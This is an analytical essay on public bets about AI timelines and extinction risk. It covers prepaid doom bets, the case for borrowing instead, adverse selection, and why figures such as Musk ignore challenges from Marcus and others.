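Sumner asked how the bet with Yudkowsky differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Extinction cancels a bank loan as surely as it cancels a bet, so a pessimist who wants money now should compare only what each costs if the world survives, however likely they think doom is.

Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He argued that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and paying back about €15,000 in four years. In his view, the market for this bet was the market for four-year personal loans. Another reader replied that there was no market for such bets, but the lack of a market doesn't improve Colbourn's price.

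Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose his collateral. After 3.67 years, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%. Both are well below the €20,000 plus inflation that he owes Grilo, so the loan would have cost him less than the bet at either rate. But the bet didn't require collateral, because Grilo trusted him to pay. Colbourn said his major motivation was to signal how seriously he took the danger.

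Grilo had a better reply to the objection, which is that a cheaper loan is no reason to refuse the bet. If the bet is worth having, a pessimist should borrow from banks until their terms become as bad as the bet's, and then take the bet too. Few people can borrow as much as they like at a fixed rate, so a pessimist with enough use for money could reach that point.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, rejected prepaid bets in *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020). He put about a 50% chance on humanity passing a "point of no return" by 2030, after which nothing he did with money would matter. No odds could therefore interest him in a later payout, and he thought a low-interest loan was better than even the best prepaid bet. When someone suggested taking $100 in 2020 and returning $1,000 in 2035, which amounts to almost 17% interest a year, he answered that he had already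 made a bet of that kind but that a loan might cost him only $130.

Kokotajlo did not lack money. He wanted knowledge and capable people to help him, and doubted that he could buy either. He suggested trading labor instead. For five years, colleagues with longer timelines would act as if his were correct, and after that he would act as if theirs were.

A reply by Andy Jones explained why loans don't solve the problem for someone who wants a lot of money. Lenders will offer an individual little more than the value of their collateral, because they see the borrower as just "a big watery bag of counterparty risk". Companies get around this by selling shares in their future profits. Jones thought the closest equivalent for an individual was venture capital, which requires a way to make money from one's beliefs. The other option he saw was a charitable funder, who would want a plan for reducing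 the danger rather than repayment.

Economists have advised pessimists to borrow. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low interest rates meant financial markets did not expect AI to transform the world soon. They wrote that anyone who thought the markets were wrong could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. When Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn, he wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. If doomers took their own view seriously, he wrote, "they obviously would so borrow".

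Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss taking out enormous 30-year loans in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine telling a bank that they will spend the money on warning the world or on luxuries, and that they expect to be dead before the debt is due. No bank would agree to that, and they refuse to lie about a business plan to get the loan.

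Even a pessimist who could easily get a loan would have reason to borrow only moderately. Suppose someone has $90,000 to divide between the years before some date and an equally long period after it. Their utility in each period is logarithmic, and interest is zero. If they are sure to survive, they should spend $45,000 in each period. If they put the chance of doom at 20%, they should spend $50,000 before the date and keep $40,000. At 50%, they should spend $60,000 and keep $30,000. They spend more in the early years, as Caplan's argument predicts, but the increase isn't massive. Only someone almost certain of doom would spend nearly everything, because surviving with almost no money would be so bad.

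Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, gives similar advice in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He thinks that borrowing and spending sooner can help a little, but that the returns diminish quickly. Even the shortest timelines he has seen leave enough years for the debts to come due. Caplan's challenge is stronger against someone who puts the chance of doom within a few years at 95% than against someone who puts it at 20%.

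### Setting the repayment aside

A harder objection to prepaid bets is that a pessimist gains nothing financially by locking away the repayment. Yudkowsky raised it against Colbourn's offers, despite having made such a bet himself, and a reader who followed their exchange agreed. Suppose Colbourn receives €10,000 and puts €20,000 in a locked account to guarantee that he can pay. He now has €10,000 less to spend before the deadline than if he had never bet. If the world ends, the locked money is useless to him, and if it doesn't, the money goes to Grilo. Another commenter told Colbourn he would do better to give PauseAI the same sum out of his own pocket.

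The locked money can earn interest, which reduces the loss. At 5%, Colbourn would need to set aside about €16,700 to have €20,000 in January 2028, leaving him about €6,700 worse off in the meantime. Yudkowsky would need to set aside about $106 to receive $100, so he would gain or lose almost nothing from the bet.

If the pessimist doesn't set the money aside, the optimist may not be repaid. In one version of the bet in *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion, Alice believes the world will end and spends everything by her predicted date. She can't repay Bob, and Bob can foresee this. A critic of the betting challenge argued in 2026 that neither side then has a coherent reason to bet, because the optimist has no reason to expect repayment if the pessimist spends the money, and a pessimist who saves it only ties up their own capital until the end of the world.

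The problem is older than the AI bets. In a discussion of doomsday wagers on Econlib (2012), a reader noticed that people would gain little from insuring themselves only up to their net worth, because they could instead sell what they owned and spend the proceeds, aiming to have nothing left on the last day. They would need debt with a long enough term.

The objection applies only if the pessimist would otherwise have spent the locked-up money before the predicted catastrophe. Colbourn said he would not have, because he put about even odds on humanity getting through the next five years and so planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway. He would give up little by pledging part of that half, and in return he could give PauseAI money now. The same would be true of anyone who owns a house and doesn't want to sell it. One reader was willing to bet up to $10,000 if the debt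 were secured against a building, though Colbourn had heard that a court might not enforce such a contract.

A second answer is that people can repay out of future earnings. Someone replying to the 2026 critic proposed that the bet resolve on one date and the debt fall due a year later. The pessimist could then spend all their savings by the first date and repay the debt from the next year's earnings. This helps a pessimist with a good salary, but someone with no savings left might default.

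Both answers work best for small bets. Yudkowsky can repay $200 without setting anything aside, and Caplan didn't need to ask for collateral. As the stake approaches the pessimist's total wealth, the optimist has more reason to demand security, which ties up money the pessimist wanted to spend. So a prepaid bet is easiest to arrange when it is too small to matter much to either side. Even a small bet may reveal little about the pessimist's view of AI. *You can't really bet on doom* remarks that some people care much more about the present than the future, or are just bad at saving, and would take $100 now for $200 later whatever they thought about AI.

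Colbourn was giving the money to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, in the hope of making extinction less likely. Critics who said that no beliefs could make his side of the bet rational were thinking of someone who would spend the money on himself before the world ended. If €10,000 could measurably lower the chance of extinction, that would be worth far more to him than the repayment. But this argument supports funding PauseAI by whatever means is cheapest, so it doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's point about loans.

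### What money is worth after AI

In a bet on growth or AI capabilities, the winner may still be alive to collect, but money might no longer be worth the same to them. Let *v* be the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, compared with its value if the event doesn't happen. If the stakes are small enough to ignore risk, the break-even credence for staking *S* to win *B* is

*S*/(*S* + *vB*).

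When *v* is 1, a bettor who stakes $10,000 to win $40,000 breaks even at the usual credence of 20%. The break-even credence rises to 33% if a dollar will be worth half as much after the event, and falls to 11% if it will be worth twice as much.

Under logarithmic utility, *v* should be low in a boom, because someone whose wealth has doubled values an extra dollar half as much as before. A person who bets on explosive growth therefore collects when they need the money less, and must be more confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking. Paying in shares, as Barnett and Sanders agreed to do, can correct for this. If share prices also double in the boom, the payout doubles too and the break-even credence returns to 20%.

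Bettors can also correct for it by changing the odds. If both think a dollar will be worth half as much after the event, odds of 8:1 give them the same 20% threshold that 4:1 would if the dollar kept its value. This is harder when they disagree about *v* as well as about the event. To an optimist who thinks money will keep its value, 8:1 implies a probability of 11%. If they give the event a 15% chance, they will refuse, even though the pessimist considers the odds merely fair compensation.

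For Kokotajlo, *v* was about zero, so no odds would have been long enough. The same difficulty affects investors who expect AI to transform the economy. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* considers an investor who bets on rising interest rates, hoping to enjoy the profits before AI makes money worthless. It argues that rates may not rise in time unless very many people start saving less, which makes the trade a bet on what ordinary consumers will do.

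Money could also be worth more to a pessimist after some events. The 2026 critic of prepaid bets suggested betting on policies that would make survival likelier, such as an American moratorium on new data centers. A pessimist who wins that bet expects to have more time to use the money, and one who loses it gives up money they expected to have little time to spend. If a pessimist puts the chance of a moratorium at 20% and thinks a dollar would be worth twice as much if it passed, they should be willing to pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it passes. They could buy the contract from someone who also puts the chance at 20% and has no opinion about AI.

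Readers of the proposal weren't sure that money would be worth more after a moratorium. One thought money would be most useful for reducing the danger when good policies had barely passed or barely failed, and much less useful if governments had solved the problem or were nowhere near solving it. A pessimist would have to guess which of these situations a moratorium would bring about before choosing a side of the bet. Another reader pointed out that if good policy led to a superintelligent AI that served everyone, only a few prestige goods might remain scarce, leaving a winning bettor little to buy.

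## Open offers that found few takers

A pessimist and an optimist who would both gain from a bet still have to find each other. A few people have tried to solve this by publishing offers that anyone could accept. Most of these offers attracted only one or two takers, often for far less money than the person offering was willing to risk.

### Colbourn's and Grilo's standing offers

By April 2024, Greg Colbourn had had an open offer on X for nearly a year to take a prepaid bet and pay back double after five years. He was willing to go up to $250,000 but had found only one taker, for about $30.

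Price did not deter optimists, who would earn almost 15% a year if humanity survived and Colbourn paid. But few people knew about the offer. Grilo, who wanted to bet with somebody very worried about AI, did not hear of it until about two months before he announced his bet with Colbourn.

That announcement drew more interest than the original offer. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, several people volunteered to bet against Colbourn, one of them for up to six figures. Another reader wanted to make such bets and asked for step-by-step instructions. Colbourn began talks with a couple of people about sums similar to Grilo's, but had trouble finding a way to guarantee that he would pay.

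He also had doubts about these opponents, many of whom came from effective altruism and took the danger from AI seriously, though less seriously than he did. He wanted to bet against an "e/acc" (effective accelerationist), someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He thought that beating people who were "basically on your side" would send a weaker signal than beating someone who dismissed his fears as nonsense.

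Grilo made his own open offer in January 2025, in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*. He would bet $10,000 at even odds that superintelligent AI, able to do any task at least as well as the best humans, would not arrive by the end of 2028, with a Metaculus question settling the bet. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by then would expect to break even, provided they were equally confident of payment whichever way the bet went. Grilo was willing to choose a later date for anyone who thought payment less likely after superintelligence arrived.

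One reader, who expected superintelligence to go badly, asked instead for a prepaid bet, in which Grilo would pay $10,000 upfront and get it back plus a premium in January 2029. The reader would refuse a premium of 100% but would start to consider one of about 50%, or 10.7% interest a year. If Grilo could earn 5% a year elsewhere, he would profit from a 50% premium as long as he expected to receive at least 81% of the repayment, and he had expected 90% from Colbourn. Grilo replied that he had already made a bet of this kind, and neither pursued the idea in that discussion.

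Another reader, Yanni Kyriacos, asked who would think that risking $10,000 against a fellow effective altruist was a better use of money than donating it to make AI safer. He added that anyone who wanted publicity should find a more prominent opponent. Grilo answered that he had been messaging prominent people who worried about AI, without success. He thought the most likely reason for the lack of takers was that people didn't actually believe in short timelines. The reader who asked for a smaller premium is evidence against this, since he objected to the price.

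Grilo has kept repeating the offer. When he reposted the economist Benjamin Jones's review of a report on explosive growth, he added the offer to the introduction. He also made it to the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in a comment under her predictions for 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year and a 0.5% chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI, so she would have wanted Grilo's side of an even bet on either. She may never have seen the comment, because the forum's staff had copied her post from another site and warned that she might not read replies.

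Manheim is the only person known to have accepted Grilo's open offer since January 2025. Their bet began in the comments under the announcement by Remmelt and Abramovitch, where Grilo proposed risking $10,000 against Manheim's $5,000. Manheim agreed to one fifth of those stakes. Grilo's other opponent is Colbourn, whom he approached in 2024.

Optimists also refuse to bet. One forum user, who put the chance of AGI within a decade well below 0.05%, agreed in principle to bet when asked, but then listed the obstacles. The user didn't know whether such bets were legal, how to make a loser pay, or why anyone would take the other side, and had no spare money for "Internet stunts" in which an opponent might disappear with it.

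The same user worried that a judge might make a mistake. Suppose a confident optimist puts the chance of AGI at 0.05%, but there is a 1% chance that the judge will get the result wrong. The optimist's chance of losing is then about 1.05%, or 21 times the chance of AGI, and most of that risk comes from a possible error by the judge.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

The 2022 offer from Barnett and Besiroglu was a response to a forum post. The post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a set date:

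- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A company trains a single model using more than 10^30 calculations, or using hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a collection called APPS on the first try.
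- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favor for 1 January 2030. Anyone who took the 2030 bet risked $3 to win $1, so they had to believe the chance of two or more milestones was above 75% to expect a profit. One reader pointed out that a person could agree entirely with the alarming post and still refuse, since the post's estimate was only about 30%, for something more extreme. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he made it because he needed only a better than 25% chance of winning to expect a profit.

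Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Their bets used up the $1,000, so the small number of takers partly reflects the small amount on offer. Another reader wanted to bet but thought others had already taken the offer. Another had replied to the post and so believed for almost a year that he had a bet, until Barnett told him they had never finalized one.

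Barnett soon regretted the terms. In mid-2022, Google announced a model called Minerva that solved about half of the MATH problems. Barnett had previously seen only examples that other people had picked out. He then downloaded the full set and found that many of the problems were routine. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet.

In a later comment he criticized nearly all of the milestones. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU. If spending on computing power kept growing at the same rate, someone would pass the training threshold within about three and a half years. The APPS tests sometimes accepted incorrect programs. Most human drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime. Only the dishwashing robot still seemed to him as hard as he had thought.

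Barnett was surprised that more people hadn't wanted to bet, because anyone who knew the tests could have seen how poor the predictions were. When a reader suggested that people with short timelines might not believe what they said, he replied that few of them had realized how weak some of the tests were, because they would have had to study the details, which he hadn't done either.

He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first due date. He didn't think he had lost yet, but expected that only a technicality could save him. Besiroglu conceded that December. One of the winners confirmed that both men had paid, and planned to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. About three years after the bet began, a reader noted that AI had passed the milestones based on tests and mathematics, but not yet the robot and Tesla milestones.

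### Why a willing stranger is a warning

Barnett and Besiroglu's bet is an example of adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract people who know something the person making it does not. Anyone who had studied the MATH problems had more reason to accept than someone who had only heard that they were hard.

The effect can be large. Suppose an optimist gives some milestone a 40% chance and offers to bet against it at even stakes. One reader in five has studied the matter well enough to know what will happen, and accepts only if the milestone will be met. The other readers know nothing, and 10% of them accept for fun. If the milestone will be met, the chance that a randomly chosen reader accepts is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. If it won't, the chance is 8%. When a reader accepts, the optimist's credence in the milestone should therefore rise to

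(0.4 × 0.28) / (0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.08) = 70%.

The optimist published an offer with a 60% chance of winning and now has a bet with a 30% chance.

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved an extreme version of this, known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose Ann and Bob both dislike risk, start with the same probabilities for everything, and then learn different things. Suppose also that neither had any reason to trade before learning them. Then they will not bet with each other if each knows the other is willing, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

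Ann and Bob must each expect to gain on average across the situations in which both would accept the bet. Whatever Ann gains, Bob loses, and they started with the same probabilities, so their average gains add up to zero and can't both be positive. Each should therefore treat the other's willingness to bet as new information and reconsider, until one of them backs out.

People who argue about AI in public rarely fit these assumptions. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree if their current credences are common knowledge between them. Colbourn and Grilo knew each other's views on extinction and still disagreed enormously, so they either started from different probabilities or didn't trust each other's reasoning. Grilo learned nothing alarming from Colbourn's willingness to bet, because he already knew Colbourn's view and thought it was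 wrong.

The theorem also assumes that people bet only to profit from what they know. But Colbourn wanted publicity for the danger, and Manheim said in the discussion of his bet with Grilo that it was also a hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he was right about the economy.

Adverse selection should therefore matter more for narrow milestones than for extinction. An AI researcher may well know that a model is about to pass a particular test, but nobody has inside knowledge that the world will end in 2027. Bettors are also less likely to have inside knowledge about a broad official statistic. The participants in the August 2026 growth bet, which uses American output per person, reached agreement in two days on X. They were also betting under their own names against people whose views they could look up, so they learned little from an acceptance.

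### Finding the right opponent

Someone with moderate views has a different problem, which is that people with more extreme views may not need to bet with them. Suppose three people can each make one bet, using a contract that pays $100 if AI causes a disaster. The optimist thinks the chance of a disaster is 5%, the moderate 20% and the pessimist 60%. The optimist would sell the contract for as little as $5 and the pessimist would pay up to $60 for it, but the moderate won't pay more than $20 or sell for less. If the optimist sells to the pessimist for $20, both do as well as they possibly could with the moderate.

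Thomas Kwa saw himself in this position when Grilo offered him the bet on world energy use. He said he was "not the best buyer of short timelines" and suggested that Grilo try someone like Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Grilo then made Lifland the offer in the same discussion. Kwa was willing to consider a small bet at even odds on a date before 2045, which he thought would still be good for Grilo.

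A person who makes an open offer on a forum hears mainly from people who happen to read it, and they often share much of the offerer's outlook. For example, Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch bet against each other on whether the AI industry would crash, even though both expected AI to advance more gradually than *AI 2027* describes. The people with the most extreme views may never meet on a forum, whereas an exchange would pair optimists with pessimists automatically.

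### Odds that favor the person offering

Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, had started with a much less generous offer. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds that there won't...* (April 2025), he offered to pay someone $3,125 if the AI market didn't crash within a year, and they would pay him $25,000 if it did. He calculated his stake as one eighth of $25,000, which makes the actual odds 8:1 and the implied probability of a crash about 11%, slightly below the 12.5% he had in mind.

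Elsewhere Ellen had put the chance of a crash that year at 40%, though without precise criteria. At that probability, he would have expected to gain $8,125. One reader said he was giving himself quite a "vig", the cut a bookmaker takes. Another thought the poor odds suggested he was optimistic about the AI market. When a reader asked why the odds were so poor, Ellen answered, "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it."

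His answer is reasonable, but an offer like this tests very few people's views. A reader who thought a crash had a 15% chance would disagree sharply with Ellen's 40% and still be right to refuse. Anyone who accepted would be risking $25,000 to win $3,125 on a crash that Ellen hadn't yet defined. He also wanted proof that they had the money.

Abramovitch told Ellen he was wrong and offered to help turn the idea into a proper bet. They settled on $5,000 from Ellen against $25,000 from Abramovitch, odds that imply a 16.7% chance of Ellen winning, and extended the deadline to the end of 2026. Ellen then put his chance of winning at about a quarter and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so Ellen expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800. Ellen later lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he expected to lose $1,250, but said he would stick to the commitment.

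### Simon and Ehrlich, Annan and Lindzen

Bets outside AI have also failed because the two sides couldn't agree on terms. After losing the 1980 bet on commodity prices, Paul Ehrlich mailed Julian Simon a check for $576.07. John Tierney reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1990 that Simon wrote back offering to raise the stakes to as much as $20,000, on any resources and any future year, but Ehrlich wasn't interested.

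In 1995, Simon offered to bet that almost any trend in human material welfare would improve. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider responded by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 predictions, to be checked after ten years. They predicted, for example, a warmer world, more carbon dioxide in the air and less tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare such as life expectancy. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics, and his opponents would bet only on the condition of the track.

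Each side could have won on its own terms, since people can live longer while carbon dioxide levels rise. Ehrlich and Schneider thought their trends threatened future welfare, but Simon's measures would show the harm only after it happened. Pessimists about AI have the same problem with economic proxies, which may look excellent until a catastrophe.

James Annan, a British climate scientist, and Richard Lindzen, an MIT meteorologist who doubted that warming would be serious, agreed on what to measure but not on the odds. In 2004, *Reason* magazine reported that Lindzen was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. Annan tried to arrange the bet. By his account, which the *Guardian* published in 2005, Lindzen wanted odds of 50:1, so that Lindzen would win $10,000 if the world cooled and pay $200 if it warmed.

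At those odds, Lindzen could have expected a profit even if he had been almost certain of warming, as long as he gave cooling more than a 2% chance. Annan found other opponents in Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, two Russian solar physicists who expected the sun to cool the planet. They bet him $10,000 at even odds that 2012 to 2017 would be cooler on average than 1998 to 2003.

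## Why public figures decline challenges

Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet, and Annan and Lindzen never agreed on odds, but all four responded to a proposal. Public figures often don't reply to a challenge at all. The best-known case in AI is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has offered since 2022 to bet against Musk's forecasts and has reported no answer.

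### Marcus's offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk wrote on Twitter that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and proposed terms in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these things in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
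- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing code together.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a symbolic form suitable for checking.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, soon matched Marcus's stake, and other experts brought the total to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, beside the Kurzweil-Kapor bet. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI. Musk did not reply. Marcus told VentureBeat (2022) that he wasn't surprised and would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line".

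Several readers objected that Musk could lose this bet even if AGI arrived. One pointed out that AGI might come before any robot nimble enough to cook, and that no one could write 10,000 lines of bug-free code without testing it along the way. Another doubted that an average person could pass three of the five tests. If an AGI could not pass the cooking and coding tests but had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the other three, it would pass all three about 73% of the time. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2029 at 70% would then have about a 51% chance of winning, so an even bet would be worth almost nothing to them.

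These objections are a good reason to reject Marcus's terms, but not to ignore him. He had asked Musk to get in touch to agree on the ground rules, and Musk could have asked for different tests. The tests may also have been easier than they looked. After AI companies released models that could take in much longer texts, one reader thought AI had already passed the film and novel tests, so Musk would need only one more. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system must pass all three.

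By then Musk had brought his forecast forward. In April 2024 he said he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). Marcus offered to bet $1 million that it wouldn't. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor, offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus made Musk the new offer in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

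A few days later, Marcus wrote that he had heard nothing and that the *Wall Street Journal* had asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply. A reader had set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and Marcus counted himself among the 93% who thought he wouldn't. "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either," he wrote. He took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work any human could, so to win, Marcus and Hankejh would need to find only one task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't.

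A challenger who says he would refuse his own offer is mainly using it to show that a forecast is absurd. Musk had also been less definite than the bet required. He called his forecast a guess, said "probably" and didn't define "smarter". Some of Marcus's readers asked how anyone would measure it, and how Marcus would get Musk to admit defeat.

Ignoring the offer probably saved Musk money. In 2024 he had forecast AGI for 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). He later said, "I think we'll hit AGI next year in '26", in an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Musk Predicts AI Will Lead to Abundance When AGI Arrives*, conceding that it hadn't arrived in 2025. On 31 August 2026 he forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus replied in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that he had offered to bet Musk $1 million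 on both the 2024 forecast and the new one, and that Musk had not responded either time.

### What a famous person stands to lose

Musk has given no reason that Marcus or the press has reported, so every explanation of his silence is an inference. One explanation is that a famous person risks more than the stake. Suppose someone with credence *p* in an event can stake *S* to win *B*. Let *Rw* be the money value of the standing they would gain by winning, and *Rl* the money value of the standing they would lose by losing. They should accept if

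*p*(*B* + *Rw*) > (1 − *p*)(*S* + *Rl*).

The break-even credence is therefore (*S* + *Rl*)/(*S* + *Rl* + *B* + *Rw*). If each side stakes $1 million and only money matters, it is 50%. But people already expect a famous technologist to be right about technology, so winning might add only $0.5 million worth of standing, and losing might remove $10 million worth. The break-even credence is then 11/12.5, or 88%.

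A lesser-known challenger, by contrast, has more to gain than to lose, because beating a celebrity could make them well known and losing to one would surprise nobody. If winning is worth $10 million in standing and losing costs $0.5 million, the challenger needs only a 12% chance of winning to break even. So even if both people think a forecast has an 80% chance of coming true, the challenger has good reason to offer an even bet against it, and the person who made the forecast has good reason to refuse.

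Larger stakes make reputation matter less. At $10 million each way, with the same values for standing, the famous person's break-even credence falls to 66%. So Hankejh's offer should have been more attractive than Marcus's to a confident person, but only if $10 million matters to them. For someone with $200 billion, $10 million is the same share of wealth as $5 is for someone with $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus called $500,000 "chump change" for Musk, though it was a lot of money to them. When the stakes are negligible to the bettor, only the possible gain and loss in standing matter, and if the loss is 20 times the gain, the break-even credence is about 95%.

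One of Marcus's readers suggested betting 1% of the reader's own wealth against 0.1% of Musk's. If the reader had $100,000 and Musk had $200 billion, the stakes would be $1,000 against $200 million, and Musk would have to be more than 99.999% sure of winning to expect a profit. When two people's wealth differs this much, a bet at reasonable odds can't be painful for both of them to lose.

A busy person may also decline because negotiating a bet takes time. Caplan wrote that he and Karnofsky had been working out the terms of their bet for about a month, and Karnofsky stood to win only $5,000.

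The $10 million loss of standing is an invented figure, and for Musk the true one might be much smaller. It should include only the extra standing he would lose by having bet on a forecast that proved wrong, rather than just having made it. Musk said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away and, according to Marcus, has said much the same every year since. Marcus complained in 2026 that the media very rarely challenge him on this. A lost bet would be harder to overlook than a failed forecast, because Musk would have to pay the winner and couldn't quietly move the date.

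Refusing can be embarrassing too. Days after the first offer, The Next Web ran an article headlined *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). If staying silent does the equivalent of $1 million in damage to someone's reputation, the break-even credence in the $1 million bet drops from 88% to 80%. The damage would have to reach $4.75 million to lower it to 50%.

### Reasons particular to executives and laboratory staff

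Answering a challenge gives the challenger publicity. Wadhwa and Marcus say that Marcus's Substack had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours of the first offer, without any help from Musk. A reply would have drawn more attention to Marcus and encouraged other people to issue challenges. Nobody involved has confirmed that Musk stayed silent for this reason.

Critics can also quote a lost bet for years, as they already do with ordinary forecasts. Marcus opened his September 2026 article by presenting Musk's April 2024 prediction as a bold new one, then pretended to apologize for the mistake.

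An executive's forecasts can affect the company's share price. Marcus, an opponent of Musk, accuses him of making predictions that err in whichever direction lifts his stock. Musk has not confirmed this. If it is true, it would also explain why he doesn't bet on his forecasts, since he benefits from them immediately and a bet would only add a penalty for being wrong.

Other executives might refuse out of caution, because investors could treat a bet as a statement about the company's prospects. This is also an inference, and it doesn't fit executives who already make bold forecasts, since those could move share prices too. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years.

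But a bet would need to be more precise than a speech. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as replacing a developer's work, and the odds would show roughly how confident the executive was. None of the thirteen bets listed earlier involves someone who was running a leading AI laboratory at the time, though that list is incomplete.

Laboratory employees have a further problem because they may know how an unreleased model performs. If they bet on a milestone, they could profit from their employer's secrets, and on a real-money market they might break insider-trading rules. Turning down a bet could also reveal secrets. If a researcher agrees to bet that AI will pass one test but declines to bet that it will pass another, outsiders can guess what the next model can do. Refusing all bets avoids this. The researcher may lose few opportunities by doing so, since a sensible opponent would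 be wary of someone with inside knowledge.

These reasons follow from the nature of the job, but there is little direct evidence that they stop people from betting. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, and he and Marcus announced their bet on 30 December. He could have been reluctant to bet while he was an employee, but he may also have lacked a suitable opponent.

A wager on mass death can also look callous, and more so coming from the head of an AI company than from an economist, because the company might help cause the deaths. Executives may decline for this reason, though this too is an inference about how they think. Marcus and Brundage anticipated a milder misunderstanding and added a note that their bet doesn't indicate whether either of them wants AGI. Caplan doesn't seem worried about looking callous. When he announced his bet with Colbourn, he joked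 that the pessimist gets extra spending money for the "Last Days". Fear of seeming callous can't explain Musk's silence, because Marcus wanted to bet on what AI could do, not on whether it would kill anyone.

### Bluffing, and public figures who do bet

Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were little more than hunches. But he might have believed it without being confident enough to bet. If he needed to be 88% confident to break even, he would have refused whether he privately gave AGI a 10% chance or sincerely gave it 75%, which "probably" fairly describes. Musk may still have been bluffing. His predicted date moved from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, which gives some reason to suspect it, though sincerely overconfident people also keep missing their dates.

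Owning an AI company is weak evidence that a person believes a particular date for AGI. The company can make its owners rich without ever building AGI. Musk has arguably bet far more than $1 million on AI through xAI, and Gizmodo relayed a report that he told its staff to expect $20 billion to $30 billion in funding a year. But much of that is other people's money, and a forecast can help attract it whether or not the forecast comes true.

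Some public figures respond to a challenge by proposing different terms. In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer challenged Scott Alexander, a contributor to *AI 2027*, to a three-year bet in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. One of deBoer's conditions was that unemployment would stay below 18%. Alexander balked and proposed ten years instead, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarizes an interview with deBoer and gives only his side. DeBoer took the counterproposal as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

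DeBoer's criticism would be fair if Alexander had predicted mass unemployment within three years. But the claim deBoer cited in the interview was Amodei's, and deBoer described it as half of all jobs disappearing within a couple of years. According to Fortune, Amodei's forecast at Davos was about white-collar jobs over the five years to January 2031. DeBoer's bet would end in February 2029, so even Amodei could have declined it without contradicting his forecast if he expected most of the losses to come late in that period. Alexander also doesn't refuse all bets on AI, since he made an earlier one with Vitor.

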